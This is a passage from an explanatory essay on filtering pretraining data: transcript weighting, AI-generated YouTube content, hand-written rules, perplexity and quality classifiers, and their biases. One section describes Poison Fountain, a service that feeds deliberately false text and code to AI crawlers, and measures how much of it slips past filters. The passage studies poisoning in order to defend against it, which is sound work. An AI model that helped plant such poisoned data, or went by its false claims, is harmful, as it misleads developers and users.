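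Kandpal and colleagues avoided the first problem by choosing filters for each source separately. They removed transcripts that were very short, toxic or probably not in English, and deleted personal details such as phone numbers. They applied a quality classifier to web pages but not to transcripts. They kept about 88 percent of the transcripts, compared with 13 percent of the openly licensed web pages. With such light filtering, transcript quality depended mostly on which channels they chose.

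The team then gave transcripts little weight in training. They trained on each transcript once per trillion tokens and on most other sources six times, including the official record of debates in the UK Parliament. YouTube made up 0.47 percent of the training mix and Parliament 1.44 percent, although the parliamentary text was about half as large. The final phase of training, which used only sources the team considered high quality, included no YouTube transcripts.

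### Machine-made video

The supply of scripted synthetic video is large, but nobody outside YouTube can measure it well. The most widely reported figures come from Kapwing, a company that sells AI-powered video tools. In late 2025 it opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts (brief vertical videos) in the feed. It judged 104 of them, or 21 percent, to be AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. None of the first 16 were. One account's feed reveals little about YouTube as a whole, and Kapwing acknowledges that only Google knows whether the recommendation algorithm or the volume of uploads explains how many AI-generated videos appeared.

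Kapwing also examined the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in all. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that Kapwing found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. These were under 2 percent of the channels, but they had drawn more than 63 billion views and earned perhaps $117 million a year. The Decoder mentions an earlier Guardian analysis that found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing channels posted only AI-generated videos. The two figures are compatible because established channels built their audiences before the tools existed.

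Many of these videos would add almost nothing to a corpus of transcripts. The most viewed channel in Kapwing's study shows a realistic monkey in comic situations, and another follows a French bulldog through candy forests to the sound of children laughing. Long narrated videos would add far more text. The Common Pile's figures work out to roughly 10,000 tokens per hour of video, so a three-hour narration supplies about 30,000 tokens, while a one-minute clip supplies fewer than 200, even if someone talks throughout.

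404 Media's *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes channels that produce this kind of material for people to fall asleep to. Their videos are mostly over three hours long and cover subjects such as medieval medicine or the American frontier. The reporter noticed them when the synthetic narrator of a video with 2.3 million views got stuck on one long vowel. Pete Kelly, who makes history videos, told the outlet that such channels can produce in a day what takes him six months. He said the results are often inaccurate because they repeat what is already on the internet, while he works from journals and books.

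The article is based on one reporter's viewing and on interviews with people who compete with these channels, so it can't show how common the errors are. But the method isn't specific to history, and a script about the next chatbot costs no more to generate than one about medieval winters.

A content farm can also use a voice generator to turn an existing web page into a video, and deduplication may miss the copy. Suppose a farm makes a video that reads the radiologist article from 2023 aloud, word for word. Kandpal and colleagues compared documents across all their sources and removed one of any pair that shared more than 90 percent of its runs of twenty words. A nine-hundred-word article contains 881 such runs, and each misheard word can change twenty of them. Five misheard words, spread through the video, would leave 781 matching runs, or 89 percent. The corpus would then keep both the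 article and its transcript, and the same prediction would appear to come from two sources.

### What YouTube will pay for

YouTube has its own reasons to discourage such videos, since advertisers and viewers dislike them. Its main tool is stopping a channel from earning money. Its policy before July 2026 already excluded mass-produced videos and channels that only read out other people's writing, such as websites or news feeds. Reviewers can't watch every video, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those with the most watch time.

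In July 2026 YouTube reworded the policy to name three categories of content that cannot earn money, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). The first is generic or repetitive videos, including AI-generated ones that follow a template and add no original insight. The second is videos that rely on shock or emotional manipulation, such as repeated scenes of animals in danger. The third is AI-generated characters who pose as human experts on sensitive topics, such as health, law, finance and politics. The examples don't include a synthetic "AI researcher" who predicts the end of work, though a channel full of such predictions might count as repetitive.

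YouTube told Tubefilter that the rules had not changed. The rules don't ban AI. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) quotes Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, as saying that the same tools can produce both "great stuff" and "content farming".

The policy has limited direct effect on a training corpus, because a channel that loses its income usually keeps its videos online, where a crawler can still collect the captions. The indirect effect could be larger if farms stop uploading because it no longer pays, but YouTube's other decisions may have the opposite effect. Mendez (2026), in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, reports that creators expected a planned change in how YouTube counts views to cause a large increase in AI slop.

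Under its policy, YouTube judges repetition across a whole channel, which a filter that checks one transcript at a time cannot detect. Two hundred videos that announce different breakthroughs in the same words might each look acceptable alone. Developers could catch this repetition by keeping the channel's name with every transcript and comparing transcripts from the same channel.

Judging whole channels can also exclude good transcripts. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026, and that creators who stay off camera say the wider crackdown is hurting them too. They complain that the recommendation algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. YouTube is also testing a survey in which viewers rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale, and these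 creators doubt that viewers can identify it accurately. If a developer selected channels by popularity or by such ratings, the corpus could lose carefully researched narration because its author stayed off camera, even though training would use only the transcript.

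## How quality rules and classifiers score a document

Most filters score a document only on its text, without considering who published it. The simplest apply hand-written rules about features such as length and punctuation. Others use a small language model to measure how closely a page resembles good writing. Many recent pipelines also add a classifier trained to distinguish chosen examples from ordinary web pages.

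### Hand-written rules

C4, the Google corpus with the strict punctuation rule, shows how crude such rules can be. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), C4 also excludes any page that has fewer than five sentences or contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a word from a public list of obscenities, or a curly bracket. Curly brackets are common in program code and rare in prose, so the bracket rule removes stray code, but it would also remove a careful tutorial on programming a neural network.

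DeepMind wrote another set of rules for Gopher, a language model, and many later pipelines copied them. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a page had to meet all of these conditions:

| Feature | Condition for keeping the page |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs or ellipses | At most one for every ten words |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | At most 90% |
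| Lines that end with an ellipsis | At most 30% |
| Words that contain a letter | At least 80% |
| Common words | At least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" |

Thirteen more limits deal with repetition. For example, a page fails if a single pair of words makes up more than 20 percent of its characters, or if more than 30 percent of its lines are duplicates. A spam page that repeats "best AI tools free AI tools top AI tools cheap AI tools" fifty times fails the word-pair limit because "AI tools" makes up over half of its characters. It also fails the common-word rule because it contains none of the eight common words.

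Rules like these catch text that isn't prose. The radiologist's unpunctuated transcript would probably pass, because Gopher's rules, unlike C4's, don't require punctuation.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested individual rules in *The FineWeb Datasets* by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same crawl. C4's punctuation rule raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, more than any other C4 rule, but it also removed about 30 percent of the tokens, which they considered too many. They looked for milder rules by comparing more than fifty statistics between a better and a worse version of one old crawl. One of the rules they chose deletes a page if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. It removed only 10 percent of the tokens and would still delete an unpunctuated transcript.

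*Dolma* (2024) kept the strict version of the punctuation rule. It reports that this rule alone did better than the full set of either C4 or Gopher rules, and that combining it with all of Gopher's rules worked best. *Dolma* also checked its pages with a model-based quality filter and unexpectedly found that the rules had not changed the proportions of high-scoring and low-scoring pages, which suggests that rules and models measure different things.

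The rules have changed little. Albalak and colleagues noted in 2024 that best practice had not changed for several years, and that they knew of no systematic comparison that could show whether the familiar rules were the best available. *FLUX* still applies Gopher's thresholds in 2026, along with some of its own, such as a limit on unclosed brackets. For other languages, *FineWeb2* (2025) replaces the eight English words with each language's most frequent words and still requires a document to contain two of them.

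Even simple rules remove a lot of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several filters to a random sample of Common Crawl in all languages in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. The common-word rule alone left 50.4 percent of the tokens, partly because it removes most pages that aren't in English. A full set of rules left 13 percent, and deduplication followed by a quality classifier reduced that to 2.1 percent.

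### Perplexity under a reference model

A developer can also train a small language model on text known to be good and measure how well it predicts each new page. If the model gives the n words of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. Low perplexity means the passage resembles the text the model was trained on. Albalak and colleagues describe the best-known version, CCNet, in which the model learns from Wikipedia and predicts each word from the four before it. CCNet's developers treat paragraphs with high perplexity as low quality.

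Such a model would probably give the radiologist's speech a high perplexity, because people don't talk like an encyclopaedia. The sentence "By 2025, software had replaced radiologists in most hospitals" might get a low perplexity, because every short run of words in it is ordinary. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four can't connect a claim with evidence two paragraphs earlier or check whether the claim is true.

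DeepMind considered ranking pages by likelihood for Gopher but decided against it. *Scaling Language Models* points out that repetitive text can get a high likelihood even from a model trained on good writing. Scoring every page would also have taken a lot of compute and could have introduced biases.

A comparison between two models avoids part of this problem. In Moore-Lewis selection, which developers use mainly to find text on a particular subject, one model learns from the wanted text and the other from general text. The score of document x is

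log P(x | wanted text) − log P(x | general text)

Text scores highly only if the first model predicts it better than the second does. A cookie notice is easy for both models to predict, so its score is close to zero. A quality classifier approximates this comparison without the need to train two language models.

### Two kinds of classifier

The most influential open classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a public testbed for filtering methods that fixes the model and training recipe at each scale so that only the data varies. The classifier uses fastText, a program that represents a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. It largely ignores how sentences fit together, but it is fast enough to run on billions of pages.

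Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages that had already passed a set of rules. The other half, the reference set of good text, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from highly rated posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenHermes is synthetic, so language models wrote many of the reference examples. The team then kept the 10 percent of pages with the highest scores.

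The table compares this with other filters. Each score is a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

| Filter added to the rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Top 20% of pages by PageRank | 26.1 |
| A language model judges whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The gap between perplexity and fastText is small, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not explore much of the variation between training runs. The choice of reference set mattered more. When they again kept 10 percent of the pages, 6.9-billion-parameter models scored 41.0 with their own reference set, compared with 35.7 with Wikipedia and 37.5 with a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. Keeping 20 percent of the pages lowered the score with their own set to 38.7.

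Penedo and colleagues trained a different kind of classifier for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of their corpus. They asked Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for use in school teaching. The prompt adds a point for each condition that a page meets:

- It gives some basic information on an educational subject, even among advertising.
- It covers elements of education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
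- It is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
- It is clear, consistent and highly relevant to pupils, like a textbook chapter.
- It is outstanding for teaching, with detailed reasoning and an easy style.

None of these conditions requires the page to be accurate. A teacher presumably wouldn't call a page full of errors outstanding, and the language model may lower its rating when it detects a mistake, but the prompt doesn't tell it to check for mistakes.

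Rating the whole corpus with such a large model would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate its ratings. An existing program turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression predicts the rating from those numbers. They rounded the prediction and kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. On 50,000 pages held back for testing, the small model's decisions matched the large model's with an F1 score of 82 percent. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that qualify and the share of qualifying pages that are selected.) The test treated the large model's ratings as correct, so it did not check whether those ratings were right.

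The DCLM classifier's scores depend on which documents its developers chose as examples, while FineWeb-Edu's depend on the wording of a prompt and how a language model interprets it. The radiologist article might score well with DCLM if it reads like a clear answer to a question. FineWeb-Edu might give it only one or two points as a piece about jobs, but a paragraph explaining how software analyzes an X-ray could raise its score to three.

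### The score and the cut

Nait Saada and colleagues set out the mathematics of classifiers like DCLM's. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, which they call the high-quality set, and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the crawl. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of documents from each, gives x the score

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

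Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

The likelihood ratio, r, is how many times more likely the document is in the reference set than in the crawl. A higher r always gives a higher score, s, so ranking documents by either gives the same order. Real classifiers only approximate this ranking. The formula doesn't apply to FineWeb-Edu, whose model predicts a rating instead of telling two collections apart.

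The developer then chooses a fraction k of the crawl to keep, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring documents up to that fraction (a top-k cut). If C(s) is the share of crawled documents that score s or less, the filter keeps document x when C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k.

The next table applies the formula to three invented documents. The scores follow from the ratios, but the positions are invented because they also depend on the rest of the crawl.

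| Document | r | s | Position in the crawl | k = 1% | k = 10% | k = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished AI speculation | 3 | 0.75 | Top 5% | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Accurate but messy transcript | 0.5 | 0.33 | Top 30% | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Spam | 0.05 | 0.05 | Top 90% | Removed | Removed | Removed |

No value of k keeps the transcript and removes the speculation, because the transcript ranks lower and a stricter cut removes documents from the bottom of the ranking. A developer who tightened the cut from 40 to 10 percent to get rid of bad writing about AI would lose the radiologist's testimony and keep the unfounded forecast.

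According to Albalak and colleagues, OpenAI filtered pages for GPT-3 by comparing each page's score with a random number instead of a fixed cutoff, so low-scoring pages had some chance of being kept. This would keep a few messy transcripts and a little spam.

### Removing bad pages

The likelihood ratio depends on the crawl as much as on the reference set. Suppose the chance of drawing a physics explanation is 6 in a billion from the reference set and 2 in a billion from the crawl, so its ratio is 3. For a chatty product recommendation, the chances are 12 and 24 in a billion, so its ratio is 0.5. The recommendation is twice as likely as the explanation to be drawn from the reference set, but it ranks far lower because it is 12 times as likely to be drawn from the crawl.

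Nait Saada and colleagues tested how this affects training. They took their web pages from RedPajama-V2, a multilingual corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the pages that survived different cuts. Each classifier was a logistic regression, which combines 384 numbers representing a document into one probability. They repeated the experiment with several reference sets:

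- OpenOrca, a collection of three million instructions and answers
- KnowledgePile, a million documents rich in factual knowledge
- the combination of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations that DCLM used
- openwebmath, a collection of mathematical web pages
- the questions in ARC-Easy, a test of school science

Even the strictest cut left enough text to train a model without repeating any.

Stricter cuts generally raised the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, except with the mathematical reference set, where the strictest cuts lowered it. The remaining pages were probably too specialised.

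The researchers then measured each model's loss on the reference set. The loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better prediction. As filtering got stricter, the loss fell at first and then rose for every reference set except ARC-Easy. This suggests that, past some point, stricter filtering stopped making the training data more like the reference set. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

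A rising loss has a precise meaning in theory. For a model that has learned its training data perfectly, the loss on the reference set is

H(reference set) + KL(reference set ‖ filtered data)

H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the reference set is and doesn't depend on the filter. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the filtered data represent the reference set. So if the loss rises, the filtered data must be moving away from the reference set. A model of 350 million parameters is far from perfect, so the experiment supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

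Nait Saada and colleagues traced the U shape to variation within the reference set. They scored the documents in KnowledgePile with its own classifier and divided them into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group, which looks least like ordinary web text. The models also got much worse at predicting the bottom group, because it looks most like web text and the filter had removed similar pages from the crawl. Averaging the results over all ten groups produces the U shape.

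The top group is also the most similar to the benchmark questions. Extra training on that group improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, while the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile didn't help. This explains how a filter can raise benchmark scores while moving the data away from much of the reference set.

The title of their paper, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describes the effect of the cut. The filter removes every document below the cut and keeps the rest in the same proportions to one another as in the crawl, however high they score. With k at 40 percent, the speculation and the transcript each appear once, although their ratios differ by a factor of six. Because the filter isn't designed to match the proportions of the reference set, it mainly removes the kinds of page that are common in the crawl and rare in that set.

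Importance sampling does match those proportions. It draws pages from the crawl so that their overall distribution resembles the reference set. When OpenOrca was the reference set, models trained on pages chosen by importance sampling predicted OpenOrca better, but those trained on the classifier's selection did better on the benchmark. Importance sampling did better on ARC-Easy only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. Similarly, when Li and colleagues mixed Wikipedia, books and other respected sources into their filtered web pages, the average score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same sources had improved more lightly filtered corpora.

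In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the crawl as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with this set as its examples and kept only the top 1 percent of pages. A model trained on those pages reached 53.8 percent. They conclude that filtering can work better than training on the high-quality data itself. But the new reference set was a filtered crawl rather than a hand-picked collection, and the second cut was also twenty times stricter, so the result doesn't show that developers should prefer filtered web pages to well-edited books.

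The researchers also tested whether the score measures general quality. Clean data should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on better pages might predict even the worse pages better than a model trained on the worse ones. This mostly held when the researchers damaged text by shuffling its tokens, but not for the classifier's scores. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the bottom 30 percent of pages better than models trained on that bottom 30 percent, and the same was true for the top 5 percent. The researchers suggest this may be because the middling pages are more varied.

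Low-scoring pages can also contain information that a large enough model can use. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but the larger ones, after enough passes over the data, did best with no filter, even though the main test was predicting text from three relatively clean corpora. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that training on unfiltered text would start to give better results than training on text filtered by one widely used set of rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. At today's scale, filtering still saves a lot of computing power.

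### Pipelines since 2025

Developers have recently combined several scores or changed the examples the classifier learns from. For *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) at IBM wanted about ten trillion tokens, far more than DCLM or FineWeb-Edu offered. They started from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and used two fastText classifiers, DCLM's and one of their own. Their own classifier learned good text mostly from textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model, and bad text from web pages that another model had rated 1 or 2 out of 5 for educational value.

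They also scored how hard each page is to read:

(words + words of three letters or fewer) ÷ sentences

A twenty-word sentence with eight short words scores 28, and a higher score means harder text. Pages about science, technology, education and health tend to score higher than others, so these categories have their own thresholds. An article about AI therefore doesn't have to be as simple as a recipe. But an unpunctuated transcript of 5,000 words might count as a single sentence and score above 5,000, which is over any sensible threshold.

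Models trained on GneissWeb scored an average of 2.73 percentage points higher than models trained on FineWeb across 11 benchmarks, and 1.75 points higher across 20 benchmarks.

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, changed the examples of bad text used to train a quality classifier. Random web pages include a lot of obvious rubbish, which a classifier can learn to reject without learning finer differences. The researchers therefore trained a preliminary classifier and used the pages it ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles as the bad examples for a new one. They describe these pages as fluent but of little use, such as repetitive instructions. In French and Spanish, this change improved the models trained on the filtered data.

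This method addresses polished speculation most directly. In the formula, it replaces p_LQ(x), the probability of finding a document in the whole crawl, with the probability of finding it among fluent but empty pages. An article of that kind would be common in that group, so its ratio might fall from 3 to below 1. The method still depends on recognisable differences in the text. Turki and colleagues chose the bad examples by score without checking whether their claims were true, so an article with false but specific details could get a higher ratio than a vague one.

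They also found that a classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected French text slightly better than one trained on French. The Nordic classifier can't have relied on French vocabulary, but they could not tell whether it had detected general features of good writing or only formatting that the example collections share across languages, such as question-and-answer layouts.

### What benchmark gains say about accuracy

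A higher benchmark score is evidence that a model has learned more of the material the benchmark covers. By training a model on FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues raised its accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours pages suited to teaching, and both tests consist largely of questions like those teachers set. A model could make these gains by training on more school science, even if the pages about AI in its training data were no more accurate.

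Some of the scores are also close to chance. In the comparison of reference sets, DCLM's best classifier scored 29.2 percent on MMLU and the Wikipedia version scored 27.0 percent, while guessing among four answers gives 25 percent. A larger run on DCLM's data, with much more training, reached 64 percent. This shows that a model can learn a great deal from the data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier.

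Mohri and colleagues tested directly whether web pages agree with benchmark answers. They searched Common Crawl for pages that shared rare keywords with MMLU questions and asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 refuted it. The figures were 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics, and 5.89 and 0.00 for world religions. Most matching pages neither supported nor refuted the answer. The test was small and relied on another model's judgement, but it suggests that correct pages outnumber incorrect ones on settled facts.

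There is less reason to expect this for claims about AI. The pages in that check dated from before 2023, when the web had much less machine-written text, and the answers to its questions had been stable for years. A statement about what the best AI system can do may be correct in March and wrong by November. Hundreds of content farms may repeat the same forecast before anyone can check it. If those pages are fluent and the few informed ones are rambling transcripts, a stricter filter could raise a model's MMLU score while making the model less accurate about AI.

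Testing for this would require questions about AI whose answers are tied to a date, such as whether hospitals still employed radiologists at the end of 2025. Developers could ask these questions of models trained on differently filtered versions of the same crawl. MMLU includes questions on machine learning, but it dates from 2020, before most of the AI events that people now write about.

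## What quality classifiers get wrong

A quality classifier can keep a page that a careful reader would discard, such as the radiologist article with its unfounded forecast. This is a false acceptance. It can also make a false rejection, which means discarding a page that the reader would keep, such as the real radiologist's rambling interview. Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake on real text, and much of the evidence suggests that both happen because classifiers respond to a page's style and subject more than to the soundness of its content.

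### Bad text that passes

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried to isolate the effect of style by rewriting web pages in Wikipedia's style. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two Nvidia classifiers that also rate educational value from 0 to 5.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
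| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or less and passed a cutoff of 3 after rewriting. The paper's abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, but the detailed results give 6 percent and list the higher figure for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Even 6 percent is a lot, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens. Rewriting every rejected page this way could increase the amount of text that passes by roughly two-thirds.

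Some of the increase may be deserved, because the rating instructions reward clear and coherent pages, and rewriting can make a page clearer. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies.

To find out why the scores were too high, the researchers asked master's students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions that FineWeb-Edu's developers had given to a language model. Three students rated each page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model that FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to imitate. A classifier that perfectly copied a model like this would therefore still score pages too high. But the researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

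Fluent text can also pass a quality classifier when its content is false. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds deliberate errors to AI crawlers, and, as described earlier, its code passed a public filtering pipeline almost as often as real code. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators check 322 of the service's documents. The annotators found defects in 68.0 percent and agreed closely on which ones. Of the prose documents, 69.6 percent had a defect and 41.8 percent stated an invented fact. One sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

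How much of the prose passed depended on the pipeline:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The raw pages did badly partly because only 28.1 percent were in English. Technical documentation is a more useful comparison, because most of Poison Fountain's prose imitates it. C4's rules kept the false text and the real documentation at similar rates, while FineWeb's kept the false text about forty times as often. DCLM's pipeline removed nearly everything, including the real documentation.

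That low figure for DCLM is little evidence of how well its classifier works, because a rule about words without letters causes most of the removals. When Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier alone, it scored 42.6 percent of the false prose above its cutoff, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. Raw pages include many menus and product lists, so a classifier could reasonably score orderly prose above them, but this one had no way to detect that the prose was false.

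FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the false prose an average score of 1.21 and pages from FineWeb 1.14. This gap is too small to show that the classifier rates false prose higher, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's larger sample of FineWeb averaged 1.19. The classifier apparently scored deliberate falsehoods about the same as other web text.

A test on news articles gave a similar result. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used the published description of the GPT-3 filter to rebuild it as a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record of accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between their scores. The accuracy ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish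 true stories, which would narrow any gap. But a filter that removed falsehoods effectively should still have shown some difference.

### Good text that fails

Gururangan and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whose writing the filter removes. Web pages rarely include much detail about their authors, so the researchers used articles from the websites of US high school newspapers, which they could match to census data by location. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019. The rebuilt filter estimated the probability that each article belonged with the good examples, and the researchers averaged these scores by school.

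Schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, each factor had a modest estimated effect with the others held constant. The average score rose by about one percentage point if local home values doubled, if the share of adults with a degree rose by 17 points, or if the urban share of the county's population rose by 14 points.

Suppose one school is in an entirely rural county where 20 percent of adults have degrees. Another has four times as many students and is in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and homes cost four times as much. The published coefficients predict a combined gap of about 12 points between the schools' average scores. But all the factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

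Quality classifiers probably mistake subject matter for quality. Among 10,000 opinion articles from the same newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5, which would penalize an expert who describes her own work.

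The filter also disagreed with human judges of writing. When the researchers ran it on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. Its scores depended far more on which question the student answered. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

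Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the question to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page where they could. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site: four quality classifiers, a perplexity score, Gopher's rules and four programs that identify English. For most of the filters, they simulated keeping only the top-scoring 10 percent of pages and, separately, removing the bottom 10 percent. A filter that treated all groups alike would keep or remove about 10 percent of each group's pages.

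The results varied widely by occupation. A classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its reference set kept 43 percent of game developers' pages, 35 percent of data scientists' and 34 percent of software engineers'. It removed 31 percent of home inspectors' pages. A classifier that used Wikipedia removed 20 percent of dental assistants' pages. If these patterns extend to writing about AI, such filters would keep more writing by people who build software than by people who use it at work, even when the users know more about how well it performs.

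Lucy and colleagues found that all the filters tended to favour individuals' pages over organisations'. Gopher's rules, for instance, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. But many organisations' sites sell products, and their pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers also did not find that pages from richer countries scored significantly higher.

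Location mattered more for the programs that identify English, which usually run before any quality classifier. One such program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for topic and page length. These programs sometimes mistake the names of people, products and places for foreign words, and they penalise pages that mix languages. They might therefore remove a Korean engineer's whole chatbot review, written in good English with a few paragraphs in Korean, before a quality classifier scores it.

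Dialect raises a similar concern. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that filters that use lists of forbidden words disproportionately exclude text by and about minority groups. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining corpora, examined 16 filters, including classifiers that look for text resembling Wikipedia and newer methods that use a language model to rate each page.

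In other languages, developers may struggle to build a working classifier at all. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three Arabic classifiers, each trained on a different combination of good and bad examples. Two achieved high accuracy on one test set but identified none of the high-quality pages. Accuracy alone can hide this failure when good pages are rare. If 95 of 100 pages are bad, a classifier that rejects every page is right 95 percent of the time.

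*Fanar* (2025), which describes another Arabic model, reused FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions to build a classifier with an accuracy of about 70 percent, which it calls comparable to the English original. Inspection of the low-scoring pages found advertisements and adult material that earlier filters had missed, so a classifier can make many mistakes and still be right about much of what it removes.

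Informal speech may also contain little that an educational classifier is designed to reward. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined YouTube comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens, since a single comment is too short to score, and ran them through a pipeline modelled on those of IBM and Nvidia. The documents generally scored low for educational value, and the researchers conclude that standard filters favour structured, knowledge-rich text and leave social conversation underrepresented. Transcripts of unscripted videos share some features with these comments, but the study didn't test transcripts.

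### Do classifiers favour machine-written text?

Many quality classifiers, including those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, learn from examples or ratings produced by language models. If they favour model-written text, they could admit content-farm pages ahead of human-written ones.

A quality classifier could come to prefer machine-written text in two ways. First, it could learn the preference from its reference set. If models wrote half of that set but only a tenth of the crawl, a feature found only in machine-written text would be five times as common in the set as in the crawl, and the classifier would learn to reward it. This advantage should shrink in classifiers trained on newer crawls, which contain more machine-written text, but an older classifier would keep it. Second, a classifier trained on a model's ratings would copy any preference that model has.

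Research on search supports the first of these routes. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) tested models that match passages to questions. After training on human-written passages, one model strongly favored human text, scoring 96.4 on the study's scale. After training on machine-written versions of the same passages, it ranked machine-written text higher, scoring −49.7. Search models do a different job from quality classifiers, but both learn from examples what to rank highly.

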